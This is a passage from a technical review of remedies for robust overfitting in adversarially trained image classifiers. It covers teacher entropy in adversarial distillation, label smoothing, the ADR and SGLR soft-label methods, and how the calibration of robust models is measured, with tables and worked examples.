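| Bartoldson | 94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 | 0.083 |
| Gowal | 28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 | 0.306 |

The least robust teacher has the most robust student. The most robust teacher scores almost 17 points higher under AutoAttack, but its student scores eight points lower. Robust saturation, an older explanation in which a small student cannot keep up with a teacher that is too large, does not fit these results, because the smallest teacher has the worst student and the second largest has a good one. Across the full set of teachers, Lee and Chung found no consistent trend with architecture.

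Lee and Chung did find that the ineffective teachers were much more confident on the student's adversarial training examples. These teachers gave the correct class a probability close to 1, which made their targets practically one-hot labels. The effective teachers often classified the same images correctly but left more probability on other classes. Lee and Chung interpret this as better calibrated uncertainty, but high entropy alone cannot show that, since a teacher could also be less confident than its accuracy warrants.

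These teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, including their training data. A second experiment, by Lee and Chung, avoids that problem by keeping the same teacher and student architecture and changing only the targets. They mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the outputs of the effective Rebuffi teacher. As the targets became more confident, the student's adversarial variance rose steadily, and robust overfitting was worse when variance was higher. This is good evidence that overconfident targets are harmful in themselves.

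Adversarial variance measures how much students trained on different datasets disagree about test adversaries. Lee and Chung split the average adversarial loss into noise in the labels, a bias and this variance. To find the variance, they take the geometric mean of the students' probabilities, rescale it to sum to 1, and average its divergence from each student's prediction:

$$\mathrm{AVar} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar{y}\,\|\,\hat{y})\big]$$

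Averaging the logits gives exactly the rescaled geometric mean $\bar y$. If A and B in the earlier example were two students instead of two checkpoints, their mean loss of 1.10 would be the sum of a variance of 0.75 and the averaged prediction's loss of 0.35. Averaging their logits would remove all of the variance. But SWA averages checkpoints from a single run on a single dataset, so it cannot remove disagreement that comes from training on different images.

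### Images that the student cannot learn

Lee and Chung suggest in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* that these failures can arise when a large teacher is confident about an image because of robust features that a small student cannot represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorising irrelevant details of the image.

To find such images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each network's best checkpoint. They called a training image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack. ResNet-18 had 5,217 such images, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. MobileNet-V2, a smaller architecture, had 8,979, and WideResNet-34, a larger one, had 1,559. Since larger networks can learn many of these images, bad labels cannot be the whole reason smaller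 ones fail. Some of the remaining images could still be ambiguous in the way Dong, Xu and colleagues described.

The theory behind this explanation uses a two-class problem. Each image contains one useful feature, either u or v, and patches of random noise. The student can learn u but is completely blind to v. On an image with the feature v, it therefore starts with a logit z near 0, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of t, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to z is

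$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - t$$

where σ is the logistic function. An uncertain teacher has t = 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. A confident teacher has t near 1, so the gradient is about −0.5. The student can reduce this loss only by fitting the noise in that particular image, and an attack on a new image can then exploit the weights that it has learned for the noise.

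Lee and Chung prove that robust test error on images with the feature u approaches zero with the uncertain teacher, but ends up at or near 50% with the confident teacher, no better than guessing. Ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way if the training set contains even a small number of unlearnable images, and succeeds if it contains none. This also gives a reason why robust overfitting begins late. The student learns u first, and as the loss on images with u shrinks, the unlearnable images come to dominate the gradient.

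The theory exaggerates the effect, since real networks lose several points of robust accuracy but do not fall to chance. It also limits the training attack to the patch with the useful feature, while the test attack can change the noise patches too, so the student never trains against the kind of attack it later fails against. In real adversarial training, the attack can change every pixel, which might reduce a network's reliance on noise.

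An experiment by Lee and Chung on CIFAR-10 gives more direct support. They built training sets of learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting got worse as the share of unlearnable images grew, both in plain adversarial training and with the confident Gowal teacher. With the uncertain LTD teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as it would if the student was not fitting the unlearnable images.

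They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The entropies below are for the teachers' predictions on unlearnable images, and the maximum for ten classes is 2.30. An entropy of 0.059 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.99, and 1.882 to about 0.46 if the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally.

| Teacher entropy | Student clean accuracy, last (%) | PGD, last (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | Late fall |
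|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33 | 42.46 | 40.68 | 7.23 |
| 1.882 | 85.10 | 54.97 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

Averaged over the five methods, the choice of teacher changes final AutoAttack accuracy by about ten points, whereas the best and worst methods differ by at most 5.5 points with the same teacher. The confident teacher's students end up about as robust as the last checkpoint of plain adversarial training in Dong, Liu and Shang's experiment, so that teacher seems to add almost no robustness.

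Preventing the late fall accounts for only part of the difference. If we add the fall back to the final PGD accuracy, the students peak at about 49.7% with the confident teacher and 55.5% with the uncertain one. Nearly half of the final 12.5-point gap therefore exists at the best checkpoints. Some of it may come from other differences between the teachers, or from harm caused by the confident labels before robust accuracy starts to fall.

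The unlearnable images could also explain why the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues works. Their robust teacher has the same architecture as the student and is taken from its best checkpoint, before it has memorised the images it cannot learn properly. It should therefore be uncertain about roughly the same images as the student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* found that distilling from the best checkpoint of this kind of teacher reduces robust overfitting, while distilling from the last checkpoint makes it worse. Memorising noise in the unlearnable training images could also make the network vulnerable on the test images that withstand an attack only at the best checkpoint, even though it still recognises their clean versions.

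### Choosing a teacher, or weighting its lessons

One practical response is to choose the teacher by its entropy on unlearnable images. To avoid training 60 networks, Lee and Chung approximate the unlearnable set with the images that a single adversarially trained network misclassifies at its peak. Across many public teachers, entropy on this set correlated strongly and positively with the student's final robust accuracy, while the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy correlated negatively with it. High entropy is useful only if the teacher also classifies the learnable images correctly, because a teacher that is uncertain about everything would also have high entropy on this set but would teach the student nothing.

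The other response is to keep the teacher and change how much each image counts. Sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), which Lee and Chung proposed in 2025, does this by checking whether the student's adversary also affects the teacher, in which case they call it transferable. A transferable adversary is presumably one that shifts the teacher's prediction, not one that makes the teacher get the image wrong, because 98% of the training adversaries counted as transferable for the LTD teacher. The share was 68% for the Rebuffi teacher, 20% for Bartoldson and 15% for Gowal, and their students' robustness followed the same order.

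SAAD gives a lower weight to images whose adversarial examples do not transfer from the student to the teacher. On these images, the teacher tends to remain confident under an attack that confuses the student, and training the student to match the teacher increases the student's variance. According to Lee and Chung, measuring transferability adds no computation. A second distillation term, on clean images, gives more weight to the images with low transferability, which recovers some clean accuracy and lets the user trade clean accuracy against robustness. SAAD improved AutoAttack accuracy over earlier distillation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

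Low transferability is only a rough guide to which images are harmful. For the Gowal teacher, 85% of the training adversaries do not transfer, but only about 10% of the training images are unlearnable for a ResNet-18. At least some ResNet-18s must therefore be able to classify most of the images that SAAD downweights, even under attack, and the teacher's confidence may do no harm on many of them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* treats low transferability as a symptom and the mismatch between teacher and student as the cause. Lowering the weight only on unlearnable images would test this. If it worked as well as SAAD, the student could keep learning from a strong teacher on the other 90% of the training set.

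## Soft labels from the model's own predictions

Distillation requires a trained teacher, and a badly chosen one can make the student less robust. Other methods soften the labels without a separate teacher, either by the same amount for every image or according to the network's own earlier predictions. These methods work on the same principle as distillation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that, for fixed adversarial examples, matching a teacher's probabilities is equivalent to adversarial training with those probabilities as labels. The two losses differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient, and the important difference between methods is the source of the soft labels.

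### Uniform label smoothing

Label smoothing mixes the one-hot label **y** with a uniform distribution over the K classes:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = (1-r)\,\mathbf{y} + \frac{r}{K}\,\mathbf{1}$$

With ten classes and r = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 and every other class gets 0.02. (Stutz and colleagues instead divided r among the wrong classes only.) The gradient with respect to the logits reaches zero when the correct logit is log(0.82/0.02) = 3.7 above the others, so widening that gap further no longer reduces the loss.

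Label smoothing is crude because it applies the same correction to every image. For a clear picture of a car, a probability of 0.82 for the correct class is probably too low. For the ambiguous cat described earlier, where 60% of similar images are cats and 40% are dogs, it is too high. Smoothing also gives "dog" and "aeroplane" the same 0.02 on the cat image, although only "dog" is plausible. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes sorting the training images by how well they withstand an attack, dividing them into equal groups and smoothing each group's labels by a different amount. The car and the cat can then get different amounts of smoothing, but "dog" and "aeroplane" still get equal probabilities on the cat image.

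In adversarial training, uniform smoothing raises peak robustness very little. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) tested values of r from 0 to 0.4 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using PGD with 1,000 steps and ten restarts. When the attack maximised cross-entropy, accuracy rose from 52.31% without smoothing to 53.02% at r = 0.3. When the attack maximised a difference between logits, accuracy rose from 50.55% to at most 50.90%, and r = 0.4 gave slightly lower accuracy than no smoothing.

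Smoothing helps more at the last checkpoint than at the best one. Yu and colleagues found that a smoothing strength of 0.2 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 40.2% to 44.6% at the last checkpoint, but only from 47.7% to 48.4% at the best. Under twenty-step PGD, the gain at the best checkpoint was 3.0 points instead of 0.7, so most of the PGD gain came from the weakness of the attack.

Without adversarial training, this problem is much worse. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that smoothing can make an ordinarily trained network withstand most gradient-based attacks, but that this robustness is not stable. Smoothing can also do harm when the labels are unreliable. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) applied smoothing only to extra images labelled by a classifier, to try to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Robust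 accuracy fell, with no clear relationship to the amount of smoothing.

### How robust and ordinary networks differ in their predictions

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) adapts the label to each image. Wu, Wang and Chen proposed it in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* after comparing the predictions of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 with those of an adversarially trained one, both trained on CIFAR-10. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities and found three differences:

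- On images from CIFAR-100, most of whose classes neither network had seen, the ordinary network was usually confident and the robust one usually uncertain.
- On CIFAR-10 images that it misclassified, the robust network tended to have high entropy. The ordinary network's mistakes ranged from very confident to very uncertain.
- A ten-step PGD attack changed the robust network's predictions much less. The mean divergence between the clean and attacked predictions was 0.11, compared with 5.95 for the ordinary network.

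Wu, Wang and Chen call this measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that divergence can't exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms, so their figures must be on another scale. The difference between the networks is still very large.

They conclude that robust networks are well calibrated, but they report no ECE, and high entropy alone cannot show calibration. Ledda and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for 23 adversarially trained models and found that the models tended to be underconfident. High entropy in robust networks also doesn't show that training a network to be less certain will make it robust, since the uncertainty could be a result of adversarial training and not a cause of robustness.

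### How ADR constructs a label

The teacher in ADR is an exponential moving average of the weights of the network in training, with the decay rate of 0.995 mentioned earlier. For each clean image x, ADR divides the teacher's logits by a temperature τ to get softened probabilities $P_t(x)$, and mixes these with the one-hot label:

$$P(x) = \lambda_x\,P_t(x) + (1-\lambda_x)\,\mathbf{y}$$

The teacher's predictions are poor early in training, so ADR starts with a high temperature and a larger share of the one-hot label. On CIFAR-10, τ falls from 2.5 to 2 over the run and the base mixing weight λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, both along a cosine curve.

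If the teacher gets an image wrong, mixing in 5% of the true label may not be enough to put the correct class back on top. ADR therefore reduces the mixing weight by the teacher's margin of error:

$$\lambda_x = \lambda - \big(P_t(x)_{\text{predicted}} - P_t(x)_{\text{true}}\big)$$

It also limits the result to between 0 and 1. When the teacher is right, the two probabilities are equal and λ does not change.

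Suppose that at the end of training, with τ = 2 and λ = 0.95, the teacher mistakes a cat for a dog.

| Step | Cat (true class) | Dog | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Probabilities before softening | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.005 |
| Probabilities at τ = 2 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Final label | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The teacher's margin for "dog" over "cat" is 0.44 − 0.27 = 0.17, so the mixing weight drops to 0.78. The label then gives "cat" 0.78 × 0.27 + 0.22 = 0.43 and "dog" 0.78 × 0.44 = 0.34. With the original weight of λ = 0.95, these values would have been 0.30 and 0.42, and the network would have learned the wrong class. In general, if the teacher's probability for a wrong class exceeds its probability for the true class by d, the true class still leads in the mixed label by (1 − λ)(1 + d) + d², which is always positive.

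ADR uses this label in both the attack and the training step. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the soft label, so the attack can increase the loss by making the network either less confident in "cat" or much more confident. The teacher adds only one forward pass per batch. An epoch on a ResNet-18 takes 83 seconds with ADR, 81 without it, and 92 with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

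### ADR's effect on robust accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Fall | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 48.81 | 43.19 | 5.62 | 83.77 |
| | Plain + ADR | 50.38 | 47.18 | 3.20 | 85.08 |
| | TRADES | 50.10 | 48.17 | 1.93 | 82.42 |
| | TRADES + ADR | 51.02 | 50.40 | 0.62 | 83.76 |
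| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 24.95 | 19.66 | 5.29 | 56.58 |
| | Plain + ADR | 26.87 | 24.23 | 2.64 | 56.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Plain | 18.06 | 15.86 | 2.20 | 49.35 |
| | Plain + ADR | 19.46 | 18.83 | 0.63 | 47.65 |

With plain training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ADR removes about half of the drop in robust accuracy late in training. Its last checkpoint is still less robust than the best checkpoint without it, so ADR works better combined with early stopping than as a replacement for it. The improvement at the best checkpoint is unlikely to be due to chance, since mean accuracy under 100-step PGD over five CIFAR-10 runs was 54.91% with ADR and 52.60% without, with standard deviations below 0.2. The gain under AutoAttack was smaller, at 1.57 percentage points.

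Wu, Wang and Chen also combined ADR with weight averaging and AWP. Weight averaging requires no extra training here because the teacher is already the averaged network. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoints.

| Added to plain training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.81 | 52.12 | 24.95 | 28.45 |
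| ADR | 50.38 | 53.25 | 26.87 | 29.35 |
| Averaging | 49.93 | 53.97 | 26.27 | 30.22 |
| Averaging + ADR | 50.85 | 54.10 | 27.51 | 30.46 |
| Averaging + AWP | 50.72 | 55.01 | 27.36 | 30.73 |
| Averaging + AWP + ADR | 51.18 | 55.26 | 28.50 | 31.60 |

ADR improves every combination in the table, but by less when the other methods are already in use. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34, it adds 1.13 points to plain training, 0.13 to weight averaging, and 0.25 to weight averaging with AWP. The last two gains are too small to mean much. The gains shrink less on CIFAR-100, where ADR still adds about a point to weight averaging with AWP. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, adding ADR to weight averaging and AWP lowered accuracy from 51.25% to 50.59%. Wu, Wang and Chen suggest that TRADES already trains on soft targets, which leaves less for ADR to improve.

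In their comparison with distillation on CIFAR-100, they report 28.50% for ADR and at most 26.70% for four competing methods, but the 28.50% is from the version with weight averaging and AWP. ADR alone reaches 26.87%, about the same as the best competitor, though it has the advantage of not needing a pre-trained teacher.

### The gradient-norm argument for self-guided label refinement

Yu and colleagues reached a similar method, self-guided label refinement (SGLR), from a different observation. They tracked the size of the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, $\|\nabla_w L(x', y, w)\|_2$. In a PreActResNet-18 run, it stayed roughly constant until the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then rose unevenly until the end of training as the gap between training and test robustness widened.

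In ordinary training with correct labels, the gradient tends towards zero. When many labels are wrong, it can grow late in training as the network starts to memorise them. Yu and colleagues therefore suspect that the network also memorises noisy labels in adversarial training, where a label is noisy if its one-hot form no longer suits the image after an attack. They also estimated how much label information the weights contain and found that it rose during the same period.

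The analogy is suggestive, but a growing gradient can have other causes. If the loss curves more sharply around the weights, the gradient is larger at the same distance from a minimum, and Yu and colleagues' plots show curvature rising with the gradient. The attack also changes whenever the weights do, which can keep the gradient from stabilizing even if the labels are suitable. Their estimate of label information relies on an upper bound and Gaussian approximations, so it is only indirect evidence.

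They also prove that some soft label reduces the information the weights contain about the labels. However, the soft label in the theorem mixes the original label with the uniform distribution, as in ordinary label smoothing, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the network's own predictions.

### How SGLR updates its labels

While ADR averages weights, SGLR averages predictions. It first combines the network's probabilities for the clean image x and the perturbed image x′, then adds them to a running average, and finally mixes this average with the one-hot label:

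$$\tilde f = \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(x')$$

$$\tilde p_t = \alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde f$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = r\,\tilde p_t + (1-r)\,\mathbf{y}$$

Suppose the running average for a cat image is 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0.0125 for each of the other eight classes. With r = 0.2, the new label is 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.0025 for each of the others. Uniform smoothing of the same strength would give 0.82 for "cat" and 0.02 for every other class. The SGLR label gives the correct class more probability and puts most of the remainder on "dog", the one plausible alternative.

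It is not obvious why such a small change should have much effect. If the running average has caught up with the current prediction p, the gradient with respect to the logits is

$$p - \tilde{\mathbf{y}} = p - r\,p - (1-r)\,\mathbf{y} = (1-r)(p - \mathbf{y})$$

With r = 0.2, this is 80% of the ordinary gradient, and it still pushes the network towards full confidence. The benefit must therefore come from cases where the current prediction differs from the average, for instance because the network has recently become more confident or the attack has changed its prediction. Alternatively, the experiments may have used softer labels than the formula suggests, since the paper's algorithm listing puts the running average itself into the loss, without the one-hot label.

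### SGLR's accuracy and calibration

Yu and colleagues compared SGLR with several other methods on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Training | PGD, best (%) | PGD, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | Clean, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.7 | 41.4 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 82.4 |
| Label smoothing | 53.7 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 84.3 |
| Distillation, robust teacher | 54.6 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 85.5 |
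| Distillation, two teachers + SWA | 54.9 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 85.4 |
| AWP | 55.4 | 54.8 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 81.1 |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.8 | 54.8 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 82.8 |
| SGLR | 56.4 | 55.9 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

SGLR reduces the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last from 7.5 points to 1.0. Its last checkpoint beats the best checkpoint of plain training by 2.5 points, so it improves on early stopping. Its lead over temporal ensembling and AWP is only 0.3 to 0.6 points, about the size of the sampling error. On CIFAR-100, SGLR raises AutoAttack accuracy from 22.7% to 27.5% at the best checkpoint and from 18.1% to 26.7% at the last. It is less effective on a larger network, where the last checkpoint is still 2.0 points below the best.

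Transfer attacks gave mixed results. On adversarial examples made with ten-step PGD against a ResNet-50, SGLR's last checkpoint scored 80.9% and plain training's scored 82.7%. With the CW attack, SGLR scored 82.8% and plain training 81.6%. Yu and colleagues take their transfer results as evidence against gradient masking, but the AutoAttack results are stronger evidence.

Yu and colleagues also measured calibration on attacked images, so theirs is one of the few soft-label methods with direct evidence about overconfidence. The ECE values below come from their supplement.

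| Attack on test images | Checkpoint | Plain training | SGLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | Best | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| PGD, ten steps | Last | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Square Attack | Best | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Square Attack | Last | 0.39 | 0.22 |

At the last checkpoint, SGLR is much better calibrated under both PGD and Square Attack. At the best checkpoint, which early stopping would select, it is better calibrated under PGD but much worse under Square Attack. Yu and colleagues plotted ECE on clean images only for plain training, so SGLR's effect on clean-image calibration is unknown. They acknowledge that the network "is still not well-calibrated".

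ECE has no sign, but comparing the two attacks can suggest whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Square Attack is usually weaker than PGD, so more of the predictions should be correct. Higher accuracy narrows the gap with confidence if the network is overconfident and widens it if the network is underconfident. Plain training's ECE at the best checkpoint falls from 0.18 under PGD to 0.07 under Square Attack, while SGLR's rises from 0.11 to 0.20. This suggests that SGLR replaces overconfidence with underconfidence, though the error is smaller under PGD.

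### Softer labels, similar classes or an averaged teacher

Softness alone accounts for part of the benefit. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, uniform smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy at the last checkpoint by 4.4 points, a little under half of SGLR's 10.0-point gain. At the best checkpoint, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points, a fifth of SGLR's 3.5-point gain.

More softness does not close the gap. Yu and colleagues varied r and the temperature T of the predictions in SGLR.

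| Robust accuracy (%) | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 43.7 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| T = 1.5 | 45.7 | 55.9 | 53.2 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| T = 2 | 45.8 | 53.9 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 47.8 |

Robustness peaks at r = 0.2 and then declines. With T = 1, clean accuracy also drops from 83.5% at r = 0.2 to 69.1% at r = 0.8. In the first column, where r = 0, the label is one-hot and the temperature should have no effect, yet accuracy varies by 2.1 points. Differences of one or two points between temperatures are therefore probably noise, but the gain of eight to eleven points from r = 0 to r = 0.2 is too large to be noise.

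The evidence about similar classes comes from ADR. As its temperature goes to infinity, the teacher's probabilities become uniform and ADR turns into label smoothing. Wu, Wang and Chen tried a grid of constant temperatures and mixing weights, and found that moderate temperatures with a fairly large mixing weight gave better robust accuracy than uniform smoothing. This suggests that the teacher's probabilities carry useful information. But a lower temperature also changes how much probability the correct class gets, and by a different amount for each image. The benefit could therefore come entirely from softening the labels of difficult images more than those of easy ones, and not from information about which classes are similar, such as cats and dogs.

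A better test would keep ADR's probability for the correct class and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. If robust accuracy stayed the same, the information about similar classes would be unnecessary.

The averaged teacher supplies the labels and can also serve as the final network. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using the average as the final network adds 1.12 points, training with ADR's labels but not using the average as the final network adds 1.57, and doing both adds 2.04. For the WideResNet-34, averaging gives nearly all of the benefit. Neither paper tests whether the labels would be worse if they came from the current network instead of an average.

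The average's effect may depend mostly on how far back it reaches. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* found that a network's best checkpoint is a better teacher than its last. ADR's teacher averages over only about one epoch, so it becomes overfitted soon after overfitting begins. This could explain why ADR leaves a fall of 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, while distillation from a fixed, early-stopped teacher leaves only 0.3 in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Temporal ensembling, whose average reaches back about ten epochs, leaves 1.0. These results come from different experiments, so the pattern is only suggestive.

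Having a useful teacher from the first epoch seems to matter less. When Wu, Wang and Chen provided one by starting ADR from an adversarially trained network, the best AutoAttack accuracy was 50.11%, compared with 50.38% from a random start. Clean accuracy rose by 1.25 points.

Once the teacher is good, correcting its mistakes may also matter less than ADR's design suggests. Lee and Chung sorted a robust teacher's predictions on the adversarial examples used to train the student by entropy. Even among the most uncertain 20%, the teacher chose the right class more than 94% of the time. They conclude that correcting such labels explicitly has little practical benefit. But ADR's teacher is much weaker early in training, so correcting its labels may still help then.

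### When softening makes a network underconfident

Soft labels lead to underconfidence when they give the correct class less probability than the network's actual chance of being right. Uniform smoothing does this on easy images. ADR can do it by a large margin because of its temperature. Suppose the teacher is 0.90 confident that a clear picture shows a car, and the other nine classes share the rest equally. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduces 0.90 to 0.50, and mixing in 5% of the one-hot label raises it only to 0.525.

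The effect then compounds, because the teacher is an average of the network it trains. If the network learns a confidence of 0.525, the teacher's confidence falls too, and the next label is even softer. On a clear image, confidence would settle at about 0.44 with ADR's initial CIFAR-10 settings and at about 0.18 with its final settings. A real network may never get that low, since the settings change throughout the run and the learning rate is small by the end. On CIFAR-100 the temperature falls to 1, which removes this effect at the end of training.

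Wu, Wang and Chen also found that networks trained with ADR generally have higher entropy than plainly trained ones, on both clean and attacked images. Their average robust test loss against one-hot labels is also higher, even though they are more robust. By contrast, Stutz and colleagues found that label smoothing sharply reduced the loss but barely changed the error. Wu, Wang and Chen describe ADR's labels as well calibrated, but without an ECE for the trained network, we can't tell whether its confidence is about right or far too low. Underconfidence is most likely on clean images, where accuracy is highest.

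Extreme underconfidence can also distort measurements of robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that both very overconfident and very underconfident models can look robust when they are not. Rescaling the logits with an ordinary calibration temperature exposed the weakness in overconfident models, but for an underconfident model the temperature had to be optimised specifically for the attack. ADR does not seem to have this problem. Its gains hold under AutoAttack, PGD's success rate levels off after about 16 steps, and accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows, as it should if the attack's gradients are informative.

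## Whether less robust overfitting means better calibration

If a remedy for robust overfitting raises accuracy on adversarial test examples without changing confidence, an overconfident network becomes better calibrated on them. But many remedies also change confidence, and soft labels can lower it so far that the network becomes underconfident. Few experiments have measured calibration with and without a remedy. Several larger studies have measured the confidence of many finished networks, but their results provide less evidence about robust overfitting than one might expect.

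### Robust models compared with ordinary ones

Grabinski and colleagues took their 71 robust models from the leaderboard of RobustBench, which ranks defences by accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained counterparts were highly confident on clean images whether they were right or wrong, and under PGD they were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones. The robust models were less confident overall and did not show this pattern under PGD. In a workshop version of the paper, Grabinski and colleagues also tested whether confidence could separate right predictions from wrong ones. On clean images it did so about equally well for both kinds of model, but under PGD it worked only for the robust models.

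These results are compatible with confidence rising late in adversarial training, because they compare two kinds of model rather than two stages of one run. Suppose an ordinary network has a mean confidence of 0.95 on its test adversaries but gets only 5% of them right. Its ECE is then about 0.90. In Yu and colleagues' adversarial training run, ECE on test adversaries rose from 0.18 to 0.43, so the final network was far more overconfident than at its peak robust accuracy, but still much less so than the hypothetical ordinary network.

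The leaderboard also probably contains few networks with severe robust overfitting, because developers compete on robust accuracy and have good reason to submit a checkpoint near its peak. Some also trained on extra images, which can remove the late fall in robust accuracy altogether. The ordinary networks in the comparison got no extra images, even when their robust counterparts did, and that could account for part of the difference in calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary convolutional networks trained on a larger dataset had about half the calibration error.

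The ECE values that Grabinski and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 are hard to interpret and are not comparable with those from other papers. The ordinary networks average 0.67 on clean images and 0.68 under PGD, and the robust ones average 0.19 and 0.27. But the ordinary networks classify roughly 78% to 95% of clean images correctly and fewer than 20% under PGD. If a network classifies 90% of images correctly and is overconfident in every bin, its standard ECE can be at most 0.10, and it should be far higher under a successful attack. The paper defines ECE with an adjustable exponent that can give more weight to the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the high values.

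Low confidence did not guarantee good calibration either. Two unusual architectures, one that normalises its features and weights and one that combines three networks, had very low confidence with or without adversarial training. They were underconfident on correct predictions but comparatively confident on incorrect ones.

### How the choice of models changes the result

Hesse and colleagues measured nine qualities of 326 public ImageNet classifiers, including calibration on clean images. Adversarial training seemed to make calibration slightly worse across a broad set of models. This conflicted with the earlier comparison, so they repeated its ImageNet part with similar models and found that the robust models were much better calibrated.

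| Models compared | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pairs, all ResNets | ECE | 0.272 | 0.088 |
| 11 pairs: 2 ResNets, 6 ConvNeXts, 3 transformers | Geometric mean of ECE and ACE | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional architecture, and transformers use attention instead of convolutions. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) compares probability with frequency for every class, not just the predicted one. With a thousand classes, nearly all of these probabilities are close to zero, so the gaps between probability and frequency are too. An ECE of 0.09 and an ACE of 0.0004 have a geometric mean of only 0.006, so the two rows of the table are on different scales and only the direction of each difference matters.

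The evidence that adversarial training worsens calibration in the broader set is weak. The difference is significant only at the 20% level, and Hesse and colleagues tested several other qualities in the same comparison, so one such result could easily be due to chance. Across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error.

The result for the three ResNet pairs is also fragile, because it may depend on a single network. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary ResNets of five depths, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, have an average ECE of 0.040. If these are the same checkpoints as in the three pairs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 together contribute at most 0.20 to the three ordinary networks' total ECE of 0.82. The third network, a Wide ResNet, must then have an ECE of at least 0.62. A network that classifies most images correctly can only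 have an ECE that high if it is severely underconfident, and the average would then not be evidence that ordinary networks are overconfident. If the checkpoints differ, the average ECE of ordinary ResNets depends heavily on which checkpoints one downloads.

A signed measure would show the direction of the error. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) describe the expected signed calibration error, which drops the absolute values from ECE so that overconfidence is positive and underconfidence is negative.

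Both surveys average over networks that differ in architecture, data and training recipe, rather than following each network from its best checkpoint to its last. Any of these differences can change calibration by more than adversarial training does. In the ImageNet study, for instance, replacing a network's linear layers with a more interpretable kind of layer more than tripled its calibration error.

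### Changing calibration without changing accuracy

Temperature scaling is the clearest example of how calibration can change without changing accuracy. It divides all of a trained network's logits by one positive number T, which changes the network's confidence but not which logit is largest, so the predicted classes stay the same. The usual way to choose T is to minimise cross-entropy on held-out images.

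Consider an invented ten-class network that is underconfident on clean images and overconfident under attack, as adversarially trained networks often are. On every clean image it gives one class a logit of 3 and the other nine a logit of 0, and it is right 85% of the time. On test adversaries the top logit is 2.5, and it is right 45% of the time. Its confidence with a top logit of z is

$$\frac{e^{z/T}}{e^{z/T}+9}$$

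With logits this simple, cross-entropy is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. For the clean images, that requires $e^{3/T} = 51$, so T = 0.76.

| Temperature | Clean confidence | Clean ECE | Confidence under attack | ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 0.76 (fitted on clean images) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1.25 (fitted on adversaries) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 |

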